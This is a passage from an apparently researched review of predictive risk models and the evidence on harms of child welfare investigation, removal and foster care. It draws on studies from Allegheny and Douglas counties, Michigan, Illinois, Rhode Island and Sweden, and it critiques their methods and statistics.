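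The timing of the score may also explain part of the difference between the counties. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams saw the score after someone read the allegation aloud but before they deliberated. In Douglas County, teams saw it after they had reached a view, and people are often reluctant to give up a view they have just defended. Neither study tested the effect of timing, but an agency could do so cheaply.

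Results from the full Douglas County trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published in 2025, also suggest small effects. Wildeman reports that staff with scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases but no more likely to close low-risk ones. *Better Together* reports that teams also took slightly less time. The trial could not show whether children were safer, partly because of the pandemic. The county also randomized by team and day, so a family reported twice could be discussed once with a score and once without.

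Screeners' decisions in Allegheny County seem to have moved closer to the AFST's scores after the county introduced the tool, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. When a technical glitch produced some wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow them. Nothing on the screen showed that a score was wrong, so they must have been using other information. This is a good reason to let staff override scores. But while a screener may notice that a score doesn't fit the call in front of her, she is less likely to notice a bias she shares with the people whose past decisions trained the model.

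### Where do agencies use these tools now, and where have they dropped them?

National counts of these tools are old and use different definitions. In 2021 the ACLU counted 11 states with agencies using them. Eiermann counted 20 states where at least one county adopted a tool for regular use between 2013 and 2020, including places that later stopped using it. Nine of the 20 had tools for reviewing open investigations. Many tools are used in only one county, so the number of states is a poor measure of how many families get a score.

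In 2026, Allegheny County still uses the AFST to screen calls, and New York City still uses its severe harm model during investigations. Douglas County has updated its tool since the trial. FREOPP (2026), a think tank that favors predictive models, also lists Los Angeles County as using one.

The federal government is encouraging more agencies to adopt these tools. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes Children's Bureau grants for agencies to design and test tools, and a new federal issue brief that promotes predictive risk modeling. Testing is worth paying for because some published claims are unreliable. FREOPP's printed report credits Los Angeles County's tool with a 23 percent reduction in child deaths and near-deaths, while the FREOPP web page for the same report attributes a 23 percent reduction to Allegheny County.

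Other agencies have abandoned their tools or plans. Illinois ended its contract for the Rapid Safety Feedback tool in 2017, after the head of its child welfare agency concluded that the tool was not predicting the worst cases. Los Angeles County dropped an earlier project, AURA, at about the same time because a test had produced too many false alarms. Both tools were meant to find the small number of children in the greatest danger, and false alarms are hard to avoid when the outcome is so rare.

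Oregon stopped using its screening tool in 2022 after people raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California's Department of Social Services gave up a planned tool partly for the same reason, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Later results from Allegheny County suggest that a tool can narrow racial gaps, but they can't show that Oregon's would have done so. Much of the improvement in Allegheny County came from its rule for high-scoring families, so an agency that adopts a similar model without that rule may get a different result.

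## How can the child welfare process add to a family's risk?

When an agency opens a case, it usually requires the parents to do things such as take parenting classes, attend supervised visits with their children and complete assessments. These requirements are supposed to make the home safer, but they take time from people who may also be looking for work or housing. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) argue that such demands can increase a family's risk and that predictive risk models overlook this. Their study, which draws its evidence from caseworkers' casenotes, is the main one behind the claim that the system itself puts families at risk.

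### Sorting the notes by topic

The notes came from a state-contracted agency in a Midwestern city. State investigators refer families there after substantiating maltreatment and opening a case. The agency's family preservation team helps parents regain custody of their children, mainly through parenting classes and supervised visits. The researchers obtained 12,391 of the team's notes on 462 families, about 27 per family. The agency took on these families around May 2019, and the records for each family ran until it left the program or until the end of 2021.

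To find patterns in the notes, the researchers used a *topic model*, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They chose CorEx ("Correlation Explanation"), which Gallagher, Reing and colleagues (2016), in *Anchored Correlation Explanation*, developed as a topic model. CorEx measures how strongly words depend on one another by their *total correlation*:

total correlation = H(word 1) + … + H(word n) − H(all n words together)

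Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about whether a document contains the word or words. Suppose "court" and "attorney" each appear in half of the notes, so each has an entropy of one bit. If they always appear together, the second word adds no uncertainty, so the pair also has an entropy of one bit and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the words are unrelated, the pair has an entropy of two bits and the total correlation is 0. CorEx looks for hidden yes-or-no labels, the topics, that explain as much of this dependence as possible. In the first case, the label "this note is about a court case" would explain all of it.

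A topic model tends to find the dominant themes in a set of documents, but *anchoring* lets researchers direct it toward themes they care about. CorEx normally gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 in each topic. Researchers can instead fix a chosen word's weight, called the anchor strength, at 1 or more, which favors a topic that is informative about that word.

Saxena and colleagues chose their anchor words after reading the notes on 30 families. They also drew on a socioecological model of maltreatment, which looks for the causes of abuse and neglect in communities and public policy as well as in parents. They anchored four topics:

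| Topic | Anchor words |
|---|---|
| Risk | anger, behavior, criminal, drug, neglect, violent |
| Protection | care, encourage, family, protective, receptive, support |
| Material conditions | insurance, job, medication, rent, resource, transport |
| Procedures | appointment, attorney, consent, court, evaluation, voicemail |

The researchers call material conditions "systemic", but a parent can lose a job or an apartment without any involvement from the child welfare system. Their claim that the system can add to a family's risk depends mainly on *procedural factors*, meaning the laws, court orders, deadlines, assessments and appointments that families and workers have to follow.

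To choose a model, they tried every combination of 4 to 20 topics and anchor strengths from 1 to 6, and looked for the highest total correlation, which tended to rise with both the number of topics and the anchor strength. They also wanted fewer than 20 topics so that people could interpret them. The model they chose had 19 topics and an anchor strength of 6, the largest values they allowed. The number 19 therefore mostly reflects their limit and doesn't show that the notes contain 19 distinct themes. Gallagher and colleagues suggest instead adding topics only until new ones explain little more.

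Four of the researchers then labeled the topics by reading the top keywords and example notes. They classed eight topics as procedural, four as risks, four as protective and three as material. Some labels go beyond the keywords. They called one topic "Risks Arising from Street-level Decisions and Time Constraints". Its keywords include "services", "help", "housing" and "therapy", and none of them suggests that a decision put anyone at risk. The topic model helped the researchers find and organize relevant passages, but their evidence of harm comes from reading those passages.

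### How procedures can make matters worse

Many of the examples are about time. One couple had missed supervised visits with their son because they were trying to find stable housing. They told the worker that the judge would want them to have somewhere to live. The worker wanted documents from the service they were using and said that not having them affected the visits. Both the missed visits and the lack of a home could count against the couple. Other parents told workers that they were overwhelmed by the week's appointments while trying to keep a full-time job.

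Parents also have to wait for services that a court has ordered. One mother was still waiting to hear from a domestic violence services provider and to start therapy. The worker encouraged her to call again and asked for permission to discuss her case with the providers. When a court orders a class, the parent and the worker have to find one with an opening at a time the parent can attend.

These delays matter more because a federal law, the Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997, generally requires a state to ask a court to end the parents' rights once a child has been in foster care for 15 of the last 22 months. A four-month wait for a class uses up more than a quarter of those 15 months. Workers also lose time repeatedly calling parents, relatives and foster parents to arrange the required visits.

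At the 15-month deadline, the law requires the state to file a petition to end parents' rights, which a judge then decides. Saxena and colleagues overstate this rule when they write that those rights must end if the parents haven't met every condition by then. The law also allows exceptions, including one for when the state has not provided the services needed for the child's safe return. That exception could protect a parent who spent months on a waiting list, but the study doesn't report how often the agency or the courts applied it.

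Some parents may not have needed all the services they had to complete. A program director at the agency confirmed that the state used to require the same set of services of every parent. In the notes, some cases began because a child was running away or taking other risks, and the parents received referrals for therapy or addiction services as well as parenting classes. An unnecessary class takes up a parent's time and can also add to the records that a risk model later uses. Refusing the class is also risky, because a worker may record the refusal as poor cooperation.

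Asking for help can also add to the hazards recorded in a family's file. Saxena and colleagues describe a mother who told her worker that she thought her apartment had rodents and that the landlord was slow to call an exterminator. The worker spoke to the landlord, which was what the mother needed, but then carried out a home safety assessment that permanently recorded the new hazard in the family's file. The assessment may have been sensible, since rodents are a hazard to a child. But a parent who knows that complaining about her landlord could add a hazard to her file has a reason to keep quiet.

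The researchers also found what they call defensive decision-making, in which workers take a step mainly to show that they did something. In one case, a mother reported that her son had been punching staff at school and aiming for other children's heads. The worker asked her to make sure he wasn't watching violent videos or playing violent games at night, and acknowledged only much later that he needed a psychological evaluation. If the boy needed treatment, the advice may have delayed it while making his mother responsible for the problem.

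Another example from Saxena and colleagues is less convincing. A mother wanted the father to join her supervised visits, and a case manager refused, citing an incomplete assessment, the father's mental health and a history of domestic violence. The case manager also admitted being uncomfortable with joint visits. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as a worker using paperwork to avoid a difficult situation. But a careful worker might have made the same decision to protect the mother and child, and we can't tell from the case note which explanation is right.

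Relations between families and workers can suffer because the same worker has to help the parents and report on them. In one case, the family planned to file a complaint and a caregiver doubted that the worker could handle the case. The worker had told the family not to speak Spanish during a visit, then explained that they could do so only with an interpreter present, because the worker wasn't fluent. Supervising a visit requires understanding what people are saying, and the agency had sent a worker who couldn't do that in Spanish.

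Staff turnover makes these relationships harder to maintain because a new worker has to learn the case and earn the family's trust. The casenote study cites earlier research for this point and does not measure turnover itself. The 2020 review by Saxena and colleagues also cites research that directly links caseworker turnover to unstable foster placements. The review lists low pay, high caseloads, administrative work, poor training and weak supervision among the reasons workers leave.

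Payments for foster care can also distort the records. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, 2022) describes earlier fieldwork at the same agency, where foster parents had considerable control over how staff scored a child's risks and needs, and higher scores meant higher payments. This could make a child look more troubled in the records.

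The same procedures often help families. Workers in the 2023 study helped parents write résumés, apply for financial aid and find beds for their children. One worker offered to look for another school for a girl whose classmates were bullying her. Another suggested an income-based repayment plan to a mother who had defaulted on her student loans and was about to lose her job. In an earlier analysis of the team's notes, which used a topic model without anchors, Saxena found some evidence that workers were more controlling with families of medium need, whom they were trying to reunify quickly, and more supportive with families of low or high need. A count of procedures would be a poor measure of harm because it would treat finding a family an apartment the same as ordering a pointless class.

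### Does a risk score treat risk as fixed?

The researchers next looked at how the topics changed over the life of a case. They reported this only for families with more than 40 interactions with the agency, whom they treated as having the most complex needs. They put each family's notes in order, divided them into ten segments with equal numbers of words, and compared how prominent each topic was from one segment to the next.

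Risk, material and procedural topics tended to rise and fall together. The researchers suggest that a worker who writes about a family's problem usually then discusses finding a service for it and how this affects the court's plan. Discussion of strained relations between workers and parents followed a similar pattern to discussion of difficulties with the plan for a permanent home. The topic of scheduling problems closely tracked the topic of street-level decisions and time constraints. Topics about partner violence and children's medical needs fluctuated considerably, and the researchers believe workers could often resolve these problems by responding promptly. Workers could do much less about low income and expensive housing.

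From these patterns, Saxena and colleagues conclude that "no temporal point estimate of risk" gives a true picture of a case. They object that risk factors are static in the models, though a parent may lose a job in March and find another in May. They also argue that the models assume a family's risk will escalate unless the agency intervenes, and that this inflates the scores and leads to unnecessary investigations. The argument about escalation had already appeared in the 2020 review. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022), which summarizes the casenote research, goes further, claiming that any estimate from one point in time will be biased.

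The graphs are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. They show what workers wrote about, and a family's danger can change without a matching change in the notes. The researchers point out that a mention of risk may refer to a single event, such as a child being bullied at school. The segments are also divided by word count rather than time, so one segment could cover a single busy week or a much longer quiet period.

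Even if a family's risk changes every month, a score can still be a good forecast on the day the software calculates it. Suppose that one family has a 1 percent chance of losing a child to foster care in each of the next 24 months, as long as it hasn't happened yet. Another family has a 4 percent chance in each of the next six months and none afterward. The chances over two years are nearly the same:

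- steady risk: 1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21 percent
- temporary risk: 1 − 0.96⁶ = 22 percent

A model could correctly give both families about the same score. But the second family needs help now, and if it gets through the six months, its original score will be far too high. A single score doesn't show when the danger is greatest, and it soon goes out of date even if it was unbiased at first.

Existing models deal with this only partly. The AFST calculates a new score for each call, and some of its predictors count only recent events, but the score can't reflect an improvement that the county's records don't show. Fitting the model doesn't assume that risk escalates, since the past cases used include families whose troubles passed. The criticism about escalation applies better to an agency that treats a high score as proof that a family will get worse without intervention.

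Saxena and colleagues also object that models don't account for how factors offset one another, as when a grandmother's help makes a mother's depression less dangerous for a child. A simple weighted sum does miss such combinations unless developers add them. Methods based on decision trees can detect them, but in Allegheny County they predicted placement no better than LASSO did, so combinations of the recorded predictors seem to have added little there. That comparison doesn't measure how much predictions would improve with information the county didn't supply, such as whether a relative was helping to care for the child.

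### What the casenotes can't measure

The examples make it plausible that procedures harm some families. Saxena and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the system poses "a significant amount of risk". They report "several" cases of some problems but don't count the families affected, so appointments could have clashed with work for 10 of the 462 families or for 300. They also don't test whether parents who faced these obstacles were less likely to get their children back.

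It has no comparison group either. To find out whether waiting for a service causes harm, researchers would need to compare families who waited a long time with similar families who didn't. Without that comparison, they can't separate the effect of the procedure from the trouble that brought the family to the agency. A parent might miss visits because the schedule is impossible, because of a relapse, or for both reasons. Estimating the effect of investigation or removal requires a study designed to identify causes.

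The word "risk" also has more than one meaning in the study. A missed visit puts reunification at risk, but it doesn't necessarily make abuse or neglect more likely. Losing contact with a parent can itself seriously harm a child, so a procedure can be bad even if it doesn't lead to maltreatment. For a model that predicts maltreatment, an impossible schedule matters only if it makes maltreatment more likely, perhaps by exhausting the parents or causing them to lose a job. If the model predicts placement instead, the schedule could matter even when the child is in no more danger, because a court may hold missed appointments against the parents.

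The notes also have limited implications for hotline screening, because the families already had open cases and most of the procedures came after the decisions that a tool like the AFST supports. A hotline model could use a missed visit only if someone reported the family again.

All the notes came from one team at one agency, and other states have different rules. The researchers chose this team because its notes were more detailed than those of the investigators, who knew the families only briefly. The notes also cover nearly two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made waits longer and visits harder to arrange.

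The bias could also run the other way. Caseworkers wrote the notes, and Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts may leave out or play down the surveillance and coercion that families experience. Workers may also omit their own mistakes. Parents might describe problems that appear nowhere in the file, so a count based on the notes could be too low. (The researchers warn against using such notes to predict maltreatment, partly for these reasons.)

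### Why foster children moved in San Diego

According to a 2020 review by Saxena and colleagues, an older study found that 70 percent of placement moves in San Diego County resulted from systemic or policy-related factors. Children who move between foster homes may have to change schools and lose friends, so the figure seems like strong evidence that the system harms them.

The figure is accurate, but most of the moves were routine. *Why Do Foster Care Placements Disrupt?* (James, 2004) studied 580 children aged 2 to 16 who entered care in 1990 or 1991 and stayed at least five months. Trained assistants used the case files to record the main reason for each of the children's 1,663 moves over 18 months. Assistants who checked the same files agreed closely on the reasons.

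| Main reason for the move | Moves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System or policy** | **1,167** | **70.2%** |
| To a short-term home or facility | 487 | 29.3% |
| To a long-term foster home or family friend | 394 | 23.7% |
| To a relative | 255 | 15.3% |
| To be with a sibling, or to move along with one | 22 | 1.3% |
| Other | 9 | 0.5% |
| **Child's behavior** | **328** | **19.7%** |
| **Foster family's circumstances or conduct** | **134** | **8.1%** |
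| **Problems with the birth family** | **34** | **2.0%** |

San Diego sent most children to a central shelter first, then to a short-term home and then to a longer placement. A child who followed this path would have two "system" moves even if nothing went wrong. Many of the other moves took children to relatives, which is usually a goal of child welfare policy. Only five of the 1,167 system moves resulted from a group home closing, a lack of funds or a placement error.

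James's data show no sign that routine moves led to later breakdowns over a child's behavior. Each additional routine move was associated with a 46 percent lower rate of a first behavior-related move, but this doesn't mean that moving protected the children. A child whose placement broke down early may have left the usual sequence of placements before making all the routine moves. James cautions that the study can't rule out other harms from repeated moves. A county that placed children directly with relatives or long-term foster parents would spare them some of these moves, and James notes that some children stayed in short-term facilities for long periods.

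The 70 percent figure is a poor guide to other places and to the present. James expected behavior to cause a larger share of moves in counties with fewer short-term facilities. The study also left out many of the children who moved most often, because researchers struggled to get reliable information about their behavior. Among the children it included, behavior accounted for 2 percent of first moves but 53 percent of sixth moves.

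The 70 percent excludes 72 moves (4.3 percent) that followed complaints or allegations about the foster family. These moves are the clearest signs of danger within the system. The complaints or allegations involved physical abuse or harsh punishment in 15 cases, neglect in 10, and sexual abuse or sexually inappropriate behavior in 9. Some of the allegations may have been false, but they concerned homes the agency had chosen to protect the children.

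## Does investigating a family or removing a child cause harm?

Former foster children make up close to a fifth of the US prison population, and about 70 percent of young people who leave foster care as legal adults have at least one arrest by age 26. *Is There a Foster Care-to-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022) cites these figures from earlier research. Agencies remove the children in the worst situations, and those children might have had more arrests than others even if they had stayed at home, so the figures don't show whether foster care causes crime. Controlling for recorded facts such as age, poverty and earlier reports doesn't solve this problem, because the records contain little about how bad things were in the home.

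Comparing the same children before and after removal can also mislead, because agencies tend to step in when a child's problems are at their worst, and some problems ease over time regardless of what the agency does. In *Before and after out-of-home placement* (2026), Cavalca, Ejrnæs and Gørtz report that school absences and criminal charges in Denmark fell markedly after children first entered care. A 2022 version of the study also followed children whom caseworkers had considered at risk of placement, and their outcomes improved too. Cavalca and colleagues therefore found little evidence that placement itself had helped children on the borderline.

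### A natural experiment with investigators

In many child welfare offices, a new report goes to whichever investigator is next on a list, and some investigators recommend removal more readily than others. Families therefore get a strict or a lenient investigator more or less by chance, and economists use this as a natural experiment.

Suppose that a strict and a lenient investigator are each assigned 1,000 children from the same list. In each group, 20 children are in such clear danger that both investigators would remove them, and 940 seem safe enough that neither would. The strict investigator would remove the other 40, the *marginal* cases, and the lenient one would leave them at home. Whoever investigates, 10 of the 20 children in clear danger and 94 of the 940 who seem safe are later arrested. Of the 40 marginal children, 16 are later arrested if they stay at home and 8 if they go into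 care.

| | Lenient investigator | Strict investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Children removed | 20 | 60 |
| Children with a later arrest | 10 + 16 + 94 = 120 | 10 + 8 + 94 = 112 |

A simple comparison makes removal look disastrous. Of the 80 removed children, 28 have an arrest (35 percent), compared with 204 of the 1,920 who stayed at home (11 percent). A researcher who knows about the list can instead divide the difference in arrests by the difference in removals:

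effect of removal = (11.2% − 12.0%) / (6% − 2%) = −0.20

Removal lowers a marginal child's chance of arrest from 40 to 20 percent. The researcher can find this effect without knowing which children were marginal. But the result applies only to marginal children, not to the 20 whom everyone would remove or the 940 whom nobody would.

The calculation is valid only if the two investigators get similar families and affect them only through the decision to remove. Offices often ignore the list when assigning sexual abuse reports, so researchers leave those out. A strict investigator might also send more parents to drug treatment, and the calculation would then count the benefits of treatment as effects of removal. The calculation also requires that a strict investigator would generally remove any child whom a lenient one would.

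### Removal in Illinois, Michigan and Rhode Island

The economist Joseph Doyle applied this method to Illinois children whose families were investigated when the children were 5 to 15 years old. *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) looked at juvenile delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment, and found that marginal children did better if they stayed at home. Baron and Gross summarize the results of a second study, on adult crime (Doyle, 2008), as a tripling of arrest, conviction and imprisonment rates among marginal children who went into care. *Causal effects of foster care* (Doyle, 2013) also found more emergency health care after placement, so these children may not have been physically safer in care. Doyle advised caution because some of the estimates were so large.

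Gross and Baron (2021), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, used the same method on 242,233 investigations of Michigan schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016 and found the opposite. Their later study of crime covered nearly 120,000 investigations of children aged 6 to 16. The table combines the main results for marginal children. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage reductions the economists report.

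| Outcome | If the child stayed at home | Change with removal |
|---|---|---|
| New allegation of maltreatment | 25.5% | −13.2 points |
| New confirmed maltreatment | about 9.5% | −5.3 points |
| Arrest by age 19 | 37% | −25 points |
| Conviction by age 19 | about 35% | −28 points |
| Incarceration by age 19 | about 26% | −21 points |

Removed children also attended about ten more days of school a year. Their math scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, though only at the 10 percent significance level. Baron and Gross reproduced the familiar link between foster care and crime in their own data, even after controlling for many recorded characteristics. The link reversed only when they based the comparison on the investigators' strictness.

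Marginal children spent 19 months in care on average. Gross and Baron found no difference in safety or schooling in the first year, but improvements emerged three to five years after placement, when most of the children were back with their birth parents. They conclude that the parents had probably changed, with the help of treatment, counseling and parenting classes that the agency paid for. Adults who had maltreated a child were less likely to do so again if the agency had removed that child. According to the later abstract of *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?*, parents also had less contact with the criminal justice system. These services may therefore have helped some families, although Saxena and colleagues found that they were a burden on others.

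The drop in allegations came mostly after the children had gone home, so fewer reports during their time in care can't explain much of it. The sizes of the effects are less certain. Children assigned to a strict investigator (at the 90th percentile of strictness) were only about two percentage points more likely to be removed than those assigned to a lenient one (at the 10th). A 13-point effect on marginal children therefore shows up as a difference of about three in every 1,000 children between the two investigators' caseloads. Estimating the effect means scaling up that small difference, which would scale up any other difference between the caseloads by the same factor.

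*The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes* (Bald, Chyn and colleagues, 2021) studied Rhode Island investigations from 2000 to 2015 and found that results differed by age and sex. Among girls under six, removal raised later test scores by 1.37 standard deviations and cut the chance of repeating a grade by 43 percentage points. The study found no detectable effect on boys under six or on older children of either sex, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out large benefits or harms. The test score gain for young girls would move an average pupil past nine-tenths of her peers, which is hard to believe as an effect of removal, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

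The Rhode Island study's sample may also be biased, because it includes only cases in which the investigator confirmed maltreatment. Investigators who confirm maltreatment readily will have more mild cases in the sample than cautious colleagues, so their families may not be comparable. When Gross and Baron restricted their own data in this way, their estimates shrank considerably. But in the records available to them, Bald and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often investigators dismissed allegations and how often they removed children.

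### Deaths after removal in Sweden

The most alarming result comes from Sweden. *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter 2025) compares judges instead of investigators, using 21,597 court files from 2001 to 2019, all from cases in which the parents or the child opposed removal. Courts assign these cases to judges by rotation. The judge decides only whether to remove the child and has little or no other contact with the family, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in outcomes to removal itself.

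Among marginal children who stayed at home, 1.8 percent died by the year they turned 19. Removal raised that share by 6.8 percentage points. Most of the additional deaths were suicides that occurred while the children were still in care. Among those old enough to harm themselves, suicides had already increased by the ninth month. Removed children had fewer planned psychiatric appointments and more psychiatric hospital stays in the months before this increase. They also committed more crimes, nearly all of them during the placement.

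Helénsdotter then read case notes and official investigations of the unnatural deaths. Poor care had contributed to more than half of them, through interrupted psychiatric treatment, inadequate supervision or neglect of the child's emotional needs. Violence, sexual abuse or bad influence from other young people had contributed to 20 percent. These findings are more direct evidence that a child welfare system caused harm than anything in the case notes from the Midwestern agency.

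This evidence applies to an unusual group. About half of the children had engaged in destructive behavior such as crime, and only about 30 percent of Swedish children in care are there without consent. Helénsdotter told the University of Gothenburg in *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* (2024) that her results do not mean courts should stop ordering care, and that voluntary placements may have very different effects.

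### How common is maltreatment in care?

Gross and Baron call maltreatment in foster homes extremely rare, citing federal data that put the share of Michigan's foster children maltreated while in care at 0.71 percent. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes most removals, refers to studies showing "horribly high rates of abuse in foster care itself."

They may be counting different things. A case enters the official figures only if someone reports it and the authorities, who also chose the home, confirm it. These figures also generally concern the adults in charge, so they can miss what children do to one another. An earlier version of the Swedish paper, Helénsdotter (2023), cites a German study in which 4.5 percent of adolescents in care facilities had experienced severe sexual victimization for the first time while living in one. The danger from other residents may be greater in those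 institutions than in a family home. The official rate is probably too low, but a figure from German institutions can't show by how much.

Gross and Baron compared removed children with similar children who stayed at home. In the first year, while most of the removed children were still in care, they were no more or less likely to have new allegations of maltreatment than the children at home. Gross and Baron suggest that the threat of removal may have made parents more careful with the children who stayed.

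### Why would removal help in one place and harm in another?

The Illinois and Michigan studies are the most useful to compare because they used the same method on children of similar ages. Baron and Gross think the results differ mainly because foster care differed. During Doyle's study period, foster children in Illinois stayed in care nearly two years longer than the national average, and they changed homes more often than children in all but two states. Michigan was close to the national average on both. Federal policy also shifted between the two periods toward shorter stays and placement with relatives.

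This is plausible, but the two states and periods differ in many other ways, and neither set of studies isolated the effect of length of stay. Marginal children in Michigan had shorter and more stable placements than other foster children. A child who stays in care for years may not benefit in the same way, particularly if the benefit depends on going home to parents who have had help.

Placement with relatives may also matter. Gross and Baron found better outcomes among children who lived with relatives than among those in other placements, but they only compared the two groups, and agencies may send the easier cases to relatives. There is somewhat better evidence on permanent homes. Simon, Sojourner and colleagues found that foster children did better at school after Minnesota increased payments to adoptive parents and to relatives who became guardians (*Financial Incentives for Adoption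 and Kin Guardianship Improve Achievement for Foster Children*, 2024). In Chile, Doyle and two colleagues ran a randomized trial of better legal help for children in care. MIT Sloan reports that the program improved children's well-being and that the savings on foster care were about four times its cost. Both results suggest that the effect of removal depends partly on what the agency and the courts do afterward.

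The Swedish and Michigan results could both be right. Judges' marginal cases are those still in dispute after an agency has asked for removal, while investigators' marginal cases come earlier in the process. American foster children may also gain access to programs such as Medicaid and Head Start, a preschool program, whereas placement in Europe rarely brings comparable benefits. The studies also measured different outcomes. None of the earlier causal studies in Helénsdotter's review had examined deaths, so nobody knows whether the Michigan children who did better in school also faced a higher risk of suicide.

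### Investigation without removal

Most investigations don't end in removal, so the effect of an investigation alone matters most for hotline screening. IRP (2021), the University of Wisconsin's poverty research institute, reports that about 37 percent of American children, and 53 percent of Black children, experience an investigation by age 18. Even a small average harm would therefore be large in total. IRP describes investigations as inherently intrusive and stressful for every family, and the advocacy group Children's Rights argues in *Pete Buttigieg’s Darkest Hours Reveal a Hidden Reality of Child Welfare Investigations* that the trauma can last long after an agency closes the case.

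The best recent estimate of the effect on children's health is more favorable. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) studies an agency that investigates by default above a certain threshold, a rule similar to Allegheny County's high-risk protocol. The study uses a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares children just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that more of the children above the threshold are investigated.

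Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the two months after the referral, whatever their age, sex or race. The rise in preventive care makes it less likely that injuries only appeared to fall because frightened parents avoided doctors. Further tests suggested that the investigation itself, rather than removal or a parent's arrest, had improved the children's health. The result covers only a short period and only children near the threshold, and records of injuries and checkups don't measure fear or distrust.

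Investigations also made it more likely that a parent would go to jail. The researchers think this is because investigators discover crimes in the home. Jailing a parent could protect a child from a violent adult or deprive the child of the parent's care and income.

Grimon (2026), in *Effects of the Child Protection System on Parents*, studied how agency intervention affects mothers, using differences in investigators' strictness and changes in mothers' outcomes over time. Intervention led more mothers to enroll in mental health and addiction treatment for about a year, even when the agency didn't require it. It did not affect their earnings or employment. But in marginal cases it could keep families involved with social services for years.

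Treatment and jail can also raise a family's later risk score, because the AFST has used records of both as predictors. The score could rise even if a mother's treatment had made the home safer.

### What this means for a risk score

The Michigan results give reason not to assume that children are better off at home. A quarter of marginal children who stayed home had new allegations, and services without removal mostly had small, statistically insignificant effects. Studies of this type cannot estimate the effect of removal on children whom every investigator would remove, some of whom could die if left at home.

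These results don't justify removing many more children either. Baron and Gross found that removal reduced adult crime most in cases that probably involved more severe maltreatment. In milder cases, the effect was small and not statistically significant. An agency that lowered its threshold for removal would add mostly milder cases, so it couldn't expect the average benefit found in Michigan.

A model that predicts removal, as the AFST does, can't show whether a child would be better off in care. If an agency counts the harm of its intervention as zero, it overlooks any harm that an unnecessary removal does to the child. If it assumes that intervention always does harm, it may leave a child at home who would benefit from care, as some children in Michigan did. An agency needs estimates for its own families and foster homes before it includes either effect in a decision rule. An agency that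 assigns investigators by rotation may already have the records to make these estimates, if it has enough cases and can follow the children for several years.

Those records can also show how much a placement depends on the agency. Only 2 percent of the investigations in Gross and Baron's sample ended in placement, so the two-percentage-point difference between strict and lenient investigators is large.

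## Can caseworkers' notes supply what the predictors leave out?

Caseworkers' notes often contain what a risk model's predictors omit, such as why a mother missed a visit or whether a grandmother is helping with the baby. They can also contradict the structured record. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* reports that workers in Washington State often described hardships in their notes that they left out of their risk ratings. Saxena and colleagues therefore raised the possibility, in their 2020 review, of feeding the text of the notes into the models. According to *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field, Coston and colleagues, 2023), Saxena's group thought this might add context, improve predictions and reduce bias, but later turned against the idea.

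### Predicting which children go home

In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) compared casenotes with two common assessments. They studied 277 families who had finished a family preservation program in the Midwest, apparently the same program the 2023 casenote study drew its notes from. They tried to predict whether the children would return to their birth parents, and more than 80 percent did.

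In the Adult-Adolescent Parenting Inventory (AAPI), parents answer questions about their attitudes to raising children. In the North Carolina Family Assessment Scale (NCFAS), caseworkers rate areas such as the family's home, relationships and safety. Both assessments take place at the start and end of services. The researchers turned the notes into predictors with a topic model, which reduced each family's entire file to 19 numbers, each measuring the prominence of one topic. They trained two types of machine-learning model on seven combinations of these data, for 14 classifiers in total, and held back about 30 percent of the families for testing.

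The best model with only assessment scores was right about 86.4 percent of the families, but it identified just 16.7 percent of the cases in which the children did not go home. The best model with only note topics was right less often but identified 35.7 percent of those cases. The paper gives these results as percentages, and together with the sample sizes they imply the following counts:

| | AAPI scores only | Note topics only |
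|---|---|---|
| Families in the test | 44 | 84 |
| Children did not go home | 6 | 14 |
| Of these, correctly identified | 1 (16.7%) | 5 (35.7%) |
| Children went home, but model predicted otherwise | 1 of 38 | 16 of 70 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy of always predicting a return home | 86.4% | 83.3% |

Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. Predicting that every child would go home would match the assessment model's 86.4 percent accuracy and beat the notes model's. One of the 14 classifiers did predict that for every child.

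*Cohen's kappa* is a measure that corrects for the problem:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A model that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, and a perfect model has a kappa of 1. From the counts in the table, kappa is about 0.20 for the assessment model and 0.11 for the notes model. In *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare*, Hall, Sage and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 machine-learning studies and rated any kappa below 0.26 as poor. Both models were poor by that standard. The notes model had a higher detection rate largely because it flagged more families. It flagged 21, five of them correctly. Picking 21 of the 84 families at random would identify five or more correctly about a quarter of the time.

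Moon and colleagues point out that a coin flip would have identified 50 percent of the children who did not go home, more than either model did. But it would also have misclassified half of the children who did go home.

The test is too small to rank the two sources. The assessment model was tested on only six cases in which children did not go home, so identifying one more would have raised its detection rate from 16.7 to 33.3 percent, almost level with the notes model. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 64 percent for the assessment model and from 13 to 65 percent for the notes model. The two models also used different sets of families, because only 145 of the 277 had complete AAPI scores. When the researchers added note topics to the AAPI scores for those 145, the new models identified none of the six cases. The results support little beyond the conclusion that neither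 model, as built, was likely to find nearly all of the children who would not go home.

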